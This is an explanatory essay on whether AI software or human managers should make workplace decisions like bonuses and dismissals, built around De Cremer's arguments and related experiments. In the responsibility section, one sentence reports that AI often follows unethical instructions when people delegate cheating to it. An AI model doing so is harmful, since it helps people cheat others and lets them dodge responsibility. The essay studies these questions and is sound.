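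Even helpful feedback can lose some of its value when employees learn that it comes from AI. *Janus Face of Artificial Intelligence Feedback*, by Zheng Fang and co-authors, describes a field experiment that separated the effect of using AI from the effect of disclosing it. AI analysis improved the quality of feedback and so raised productivity, but telling employees that the feedback came from AI lowered productivity. A company can't honestly avoid that loss by keeping quiet about the AI, but it can decide whether to use the feedback to help employees improve or to punish them.

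## Why should a human manager have the final say?

De Cremer would let software advise Ana's manager about her bonus, but he wants the manager to make the decision and answer for it. He gives three reasons for leaving final authority with people: people accept decisions more readily when a human leads, only people can bear responsibility, and software lacks moral judgement.

He often makes these points together, but one could be true without the others. For example, an experiment might show that workers prefer human managers without showing that software is bad at moral judgement.

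### How much influence people will give to software

De Cremer and McGuire ran two experiments, with 237 and 684 participants, on how people want to share decisions with an algorithm. Participants thought it unfair for the algorithm to lead, and they accepted high financial costs to avoid this. But they didn't want to exclude the algorithm, and seemed to prefer a partnership of about 60% human and 40% algorithm.

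In five studies, Haesevoets, De Cremer and colleagues (2021), in *Human-machine collaboration in managerial decision making*, asked 1,025 managers about different ways of splitting decision-making between humans and machines. Acceptance rose with the human share up to about 70%, then leveled off. About half of the managers wanted humans to have more say than machines, and 30% wanted humans in complete control. Another 15% preferred an equal partnership, and 5% wanted machines to have more say.

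With a weight of 30%, the software's judgement counts toward the result, but less than the manager's. *Trust and AI weight* (2025), a study of Chinese managers, distinguishes this from letting AI decide alone and from letting it only assist. Suppose the warehouse rates packers out of 100 and pays the bonus for 80 or more. Ana's manager gives her 90 because of the training weeks, and the software gives her 60. With a 70–30 split her rating is 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 60 = 81, so she gets the bonus. With a 60–40 split it is 78, and she doesn't. A manager with a right of veto could ignore the software's 60 and give her the bonus regardless.

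It is harder to see how weights would work for a yes-or-no decision. If one manager and one program vote on whether to fire Ana, a manager with 60% of the vote wins every disagreement, just as a manager with 100% would. The percentages are probably best read as a rough measure of how much influence feels right. A veto also doesn't keep the software's influence below 30%, because a manager who approves every recommendation is in effect letting the software decide, despite having final authority.

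The managers in these studies also had an interest in the answer, since they were saying how much authority managers should give up. Packers might answer differently. But managers aren't the only people who want to stay in charge. In *Human–AI collaboration*, people who played a game with AI teammates preferred teammates that deferred to them and let them contribute. The paper describes a trade-off between such preferences and performance.

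The preferred share may also change. *Trust and AI weight* surveyed 111 managers about recruitment and found that those who trusted AI more were more willing to work with it and gave it more weight. In a second survey, which asked 210 managers about performance evaluation, trust was less strongly linked to willingness to work with AI among managers who thought it had free will, in the sense of setting its own goals. These are correlations, but they suggest that managers might give reliable software more than 30% while remaining wary of software that seems to act independently.

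### Do people prefer humans as such?

McGuire and De Cremer (2023), in *Algorithms, leadership, and morality*, tested whether people want a human leader because of the leader's moral values. Participants judged a moral decision made in an organization by an algorithm, a human leader, or a human leader they knew to be humble. They rated the algorithm's decision as less fair, trustworthy and legitimate. They were also less willing to accept it and thought worse of the organization for using an algorithm.

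The two human leaders did not differ significantly on any of these measures. If people preferred human leaders for their moral values, evidence of a value such as humility should have made the leader more attractive. McGuire and De Cremer conclude that people prefer human leaders mainly because they are human, and they call this the "mere human effect".

That conclusion depends on finding no difference between the human leaders, and the experiment was too small to make this finding convincing. McGuire and De Cremer aimed for 176 people across the three groups and fell just short. With fewer than 60 people in a typical group, they would have missed a real difference of 0.3 standard deviations more than half the time.

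People may also assume that any leader has ordinary decency, so learning that one is humble may add little. A more revealing study would compare the algorithm with a human leader whom participants know to be callous. If they still preferred the human, the leader's moral values could hardly be the reason. They might instead value something else about having a human leader, such as the freedom to make an exception to a rule.

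### When people choose the algorithm

The main experiment in Chugunova and Luhan's *Ruled by robots*, whose final version was published in 2024, casts doubt on the idea that everyone wants humans to lead. The researchers had 212 people, nearly all students, earn tokens through luck (a coin toss), effort (counting zeros) and talent (a puzzle from an intelligence test). They then put the participants in pairs and let them choose whether a person with no stake in the result or an algorithm would redistribute each pair's earnings. The algorithm imitated the answers of 506 people whom the researchers had asked what would be fair. If 76% of those people had left a certain gap in earnings alone, the algorithm had a 76% chance of doing the same.

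Participants chose the algorithm 63% of the time. Fear of bias does not seem to explain this. In one version of the experiment, everyone, including the person who might decide, knew which of two paintings the others preferred. Even such a trivial difference can lead people to favor their own group, but participants still chose the algorithm 64% of the time.

Participants were nevertheless slightly more satisfied when a human made the decision, regardless of how the money was divided. They especially disliked divisions that followed no consistent principle of fairness. The algorithm handled each type of token separately, and 13% of its decisions were inconsistent, compared with 3% of human decisions. Chugunova and Luhan suggested in their 2022 draft that this inconsistency partly explains why participants were less satisfied with the algorithm.

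De Cremer could point out that the participants liked human decisions better once they had experienced both. Those who had earned more than their partner through effort or talent were also more likely to ask for a human. Ana, who has completed three weeks of training, might ask for one too. But the participants were dividing a few euros with a stranger, and none of them had to work for the person or the algorithm afterwards.

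*Perceived Fairness of Human Managers Compared with Artificial Intelligence* (Qin, Jia and colleagues, 2023) reports a field experiment on real employees that compared AI with human managers in structured evaluations that relied heavily on data. Employees thought the AI was both fairer and more accurate than the average human manager. Good managers may do better than the average, and the results may differ for less structured work, but the finding still conflicts with the claim that employees regard evaluation by an algorithm as unfair in general.

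Outside the workplace, people seem willing to give up human involvement for better results. *Worse Than Human?* (2022) reports that consumers preferred algorithms to humans for decisions about themselves in a range of scenarios, and that cost, speed and accuracy strongly affected their choices. In *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, people chose between humans and algorithms that performed equally well on average. They favored humans by 7.6 percentage points in a scenario about crime and by 4.3 in one about loans. These margins are small, and well below the one Wang and colleagues found among job seekers. A modest gain in accuracy could reverse preferences this weak, so the case for human managers based on acceptance is likely to weaken as software improves.

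### Does a human partner restore dignity?

Giving a human manager the final say may not reduce the feeling of disrespect. In *Dignity and use of algorithm in performance evaluation*, Zhang and Amos (2024) found in three experiments that people evaluated by algorithms felt less dignity and therefore thought the process less fair. Giving them a justification for using the algorithm improved their sense of dignity, but having a human and an algorithm carry out the evaluation together did not.

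More participants in the collaboration groups than in the others failed a question about which scenario they had read. This left those groups smaller, which could have made a small benefit hard to detect. But Granulo and colleagues also found that algorithmic evaluation did harm when a human manager was still involved. Ana may feel no better knowing that her manager looked at the software's score before signing it. She might feel better if the warehouse explained why it uses the software, which it could do without changing who decides.

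Even if every worker wanted a human manager, the company would not necessarily owe them one. Employees might also prefer a manager of their own nationality, but few people would think that justified hiring one. Workers' preference for human managers does give the employer a practical reason to keep humans in charge, because people cooperate less with decisions they reject. De Cremer needs his other two arguments to show that it would be wrong to let software decide.

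### Who answers for the decision?

De Cremer developed the argument from responsibility in essays with Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion. One of them, *The ethical AI–paradox* (2021), is subtitled "why better technology needs more and not less human responsibility". In Thinkers50's 2021 talk *The Organizational Application of AI*, De Cremer used Mark Zuckerberg as an example. He said that Zuckerberg had at first thought his main responsibility as an engineer was to develop the best possible technology, but that he was also responsible for what happened on the platform.

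Making the software more capable does little to weaken this argument. If the warehouse's software wrongly fires Ana, it can't give her a meaningful apology and a court can't make it pay her, even if it makes fewer mistakes than any manager. Delegating more decisions to software also increases the number that someone needs to answer for.

However, the argument doesn't show that a manager must decide each case. If a decision only carries out an earlier choice, as De Cremer says, the executives who chose the software and its rules are already responsible for what it does to Ana, even if nobody at the warehouse sees her file. The company could accept full liability, pay compensation for errors and let the software decide.

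The best response is that responsibility this distant tends not to affect how people behave. Zoe Rahwan and Nils Köbis, interviewed in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Tempted to cheat?*, report that people are more likely to cheat when they delegate a task to AI, and that the AI often follows unethical instructions. An executive who sets a harsh target and lets software enforce it may never have to think about the people who miss it. A manager who has to sign Ana's dismissal and explain it to her is more likely to ask whether it is right.

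Giving a manager the final say only works if the manager has the time and power to disagree. If the company expects hundreds of approvals a day, the manager will take the blame for decisions that the software effectively made, while the executives who set it up are better protected than before.

### Can software make moral judgements?

De Cremer and Kasparov use chess to explain why they think software lacks moral judgement. AI plays far better than any human, and Kasparov has learned two or three new moves from it. In the Thinkers50 talk, De Cremer rejected the idea that AI could therefore become better than people at ethics too. He said that AI has no intentions, common sense or cultural sensitivity, and that most ethical decisions fall into gray zones where someone has to make a judgement call. He criticized Google for offering "ethics as a service", which he thinks turns ethics into a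 technical problem. In 2022 he published *Machines are not moral role models* in *Nature Human Behaviour*.

*The Challenges of Algorithm-Based HR Decision-Making for Personal Integrity* similarly argues that algorithms lack moral imagination, the ability to see possibilities that the existing rules leave out. The warehouse's rule allows only two responses to Ana's 93%, paying the bonus or refusing it. A manager with moral imagination might notice that the rule punishes people for training their colleagues and try to get it changed.

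This argument has weakened more over time than De Cremer's other two. A current language model can discuss Ana's case, point out the problem with the rule and suggest a better one. Here too, De Cremer hedged his claim with "at the moment".

De Cremer may be right that AI has no intentions or understanding of human experience, but it is less clear why that should disqualify it from deciding. Even if the software's moral judgements were as good as a manager's, Ana could object that it doesn't care about her, a complaint about respect, and that it can't answer for what it does, a complaint about responsibility. Neither objection would show that it had judged her case badly.

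Chess suggests a more lasting reason for caution. A chess program can learn from millions of games because everyone agrees who won. Nobody has a comparable record of which gray-zone decisions at work were right, so it is hard to show that software has become better than people at making them, and just as hard to show that a particular manager is good at them.

Human managers also have favorites and bad days. De Cremer says that complaining about bias in AI is like complaining about your reflection, because AI learns from data that people have produced. If so, taking decisions away from the software returns them to the source of the bias. He says companies should use AI to find their own blind spots and learn from them. The software could, for instance, show Ana's manager that employees regularly lose their bonuses when they train others, and leave the manager to act on it.

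### What a human override can cost

Keeping a person in charge can make decisions worse. In the experiment reported in *Putting a human in the loop*, participants could hand a decision to an algorithm or to another person, knowing that both were equally accurate. They chose the algorithm 66% of the time. When they could adjust its recommendation, they chose the algorithm 7 percentage points more often and felt more confident in the result, but accuracy fell. This finding is difficult for De Cremer, because letting people adjust an algorithm's recommendations makes them more willing to use it but sacrifices some of its accuracy.

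One of De Cremer's replies to the objection from accuracy is that how serious errors are matters as well as how many there are. In the Thinkers50 talk, he said that people will accept a search engine that gives a perfect answer 80% of the time, but not a self-driving car that avoids killing people 80% of the time. He concludes that people should keep control when the stakes are high. That follows only if people make fewer serious errors than the software, since a human driver who killed more people than the self-driving car would be no improvement.

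His stronger reply is that software can accurately predict what a company has measured and still miss what the company should care about. De Cremer says he looks for potential when hiring researchers, which he can't reduce to a criterion, whereas AI picks people for what they can do today. The managers at Peru's environmental agency likewise knew things about their analysts that weren't in the data. An override is most likely to help when the manager has relevant information that the software lacks, as with Ana's training weeks.

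De Cremer still wants companies to use the software for what it does well. He and Kasparov call the combination of human and machine abilities "augmented intelligence".

### Dismissal

The case for a human decision seems most urgent when someone may lose their job, but De Cremer's experiments don't clearly test dismissal. His studies with Chun and colleagues dealt with job interviews and performance reviews. His work with McGuire concerns sharing decisions with algorithms and moral decisions by leaders in general.

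Bankins and colleagues included dismissal among their hypothetical decisions, but found no clear difference in respect between human and algorithmic decisions when the news was bad. Workers may react differently to a real dismissal, which researchers can't ethically assign at random. For now, the argument for having a person decide dismissals rests more on responsibility than on evidence about how workers feel.

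European Union law already takes this approach to platforms such as Uber. Article 10 of the Platform Work Directive (2024) requires a human being to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's contract or account, or any decision that does equivalent harm. The directive gave member states until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. It applies only to digital labor platforms, so it would not protect someone like Ana, who works for an ordinary warehouse.
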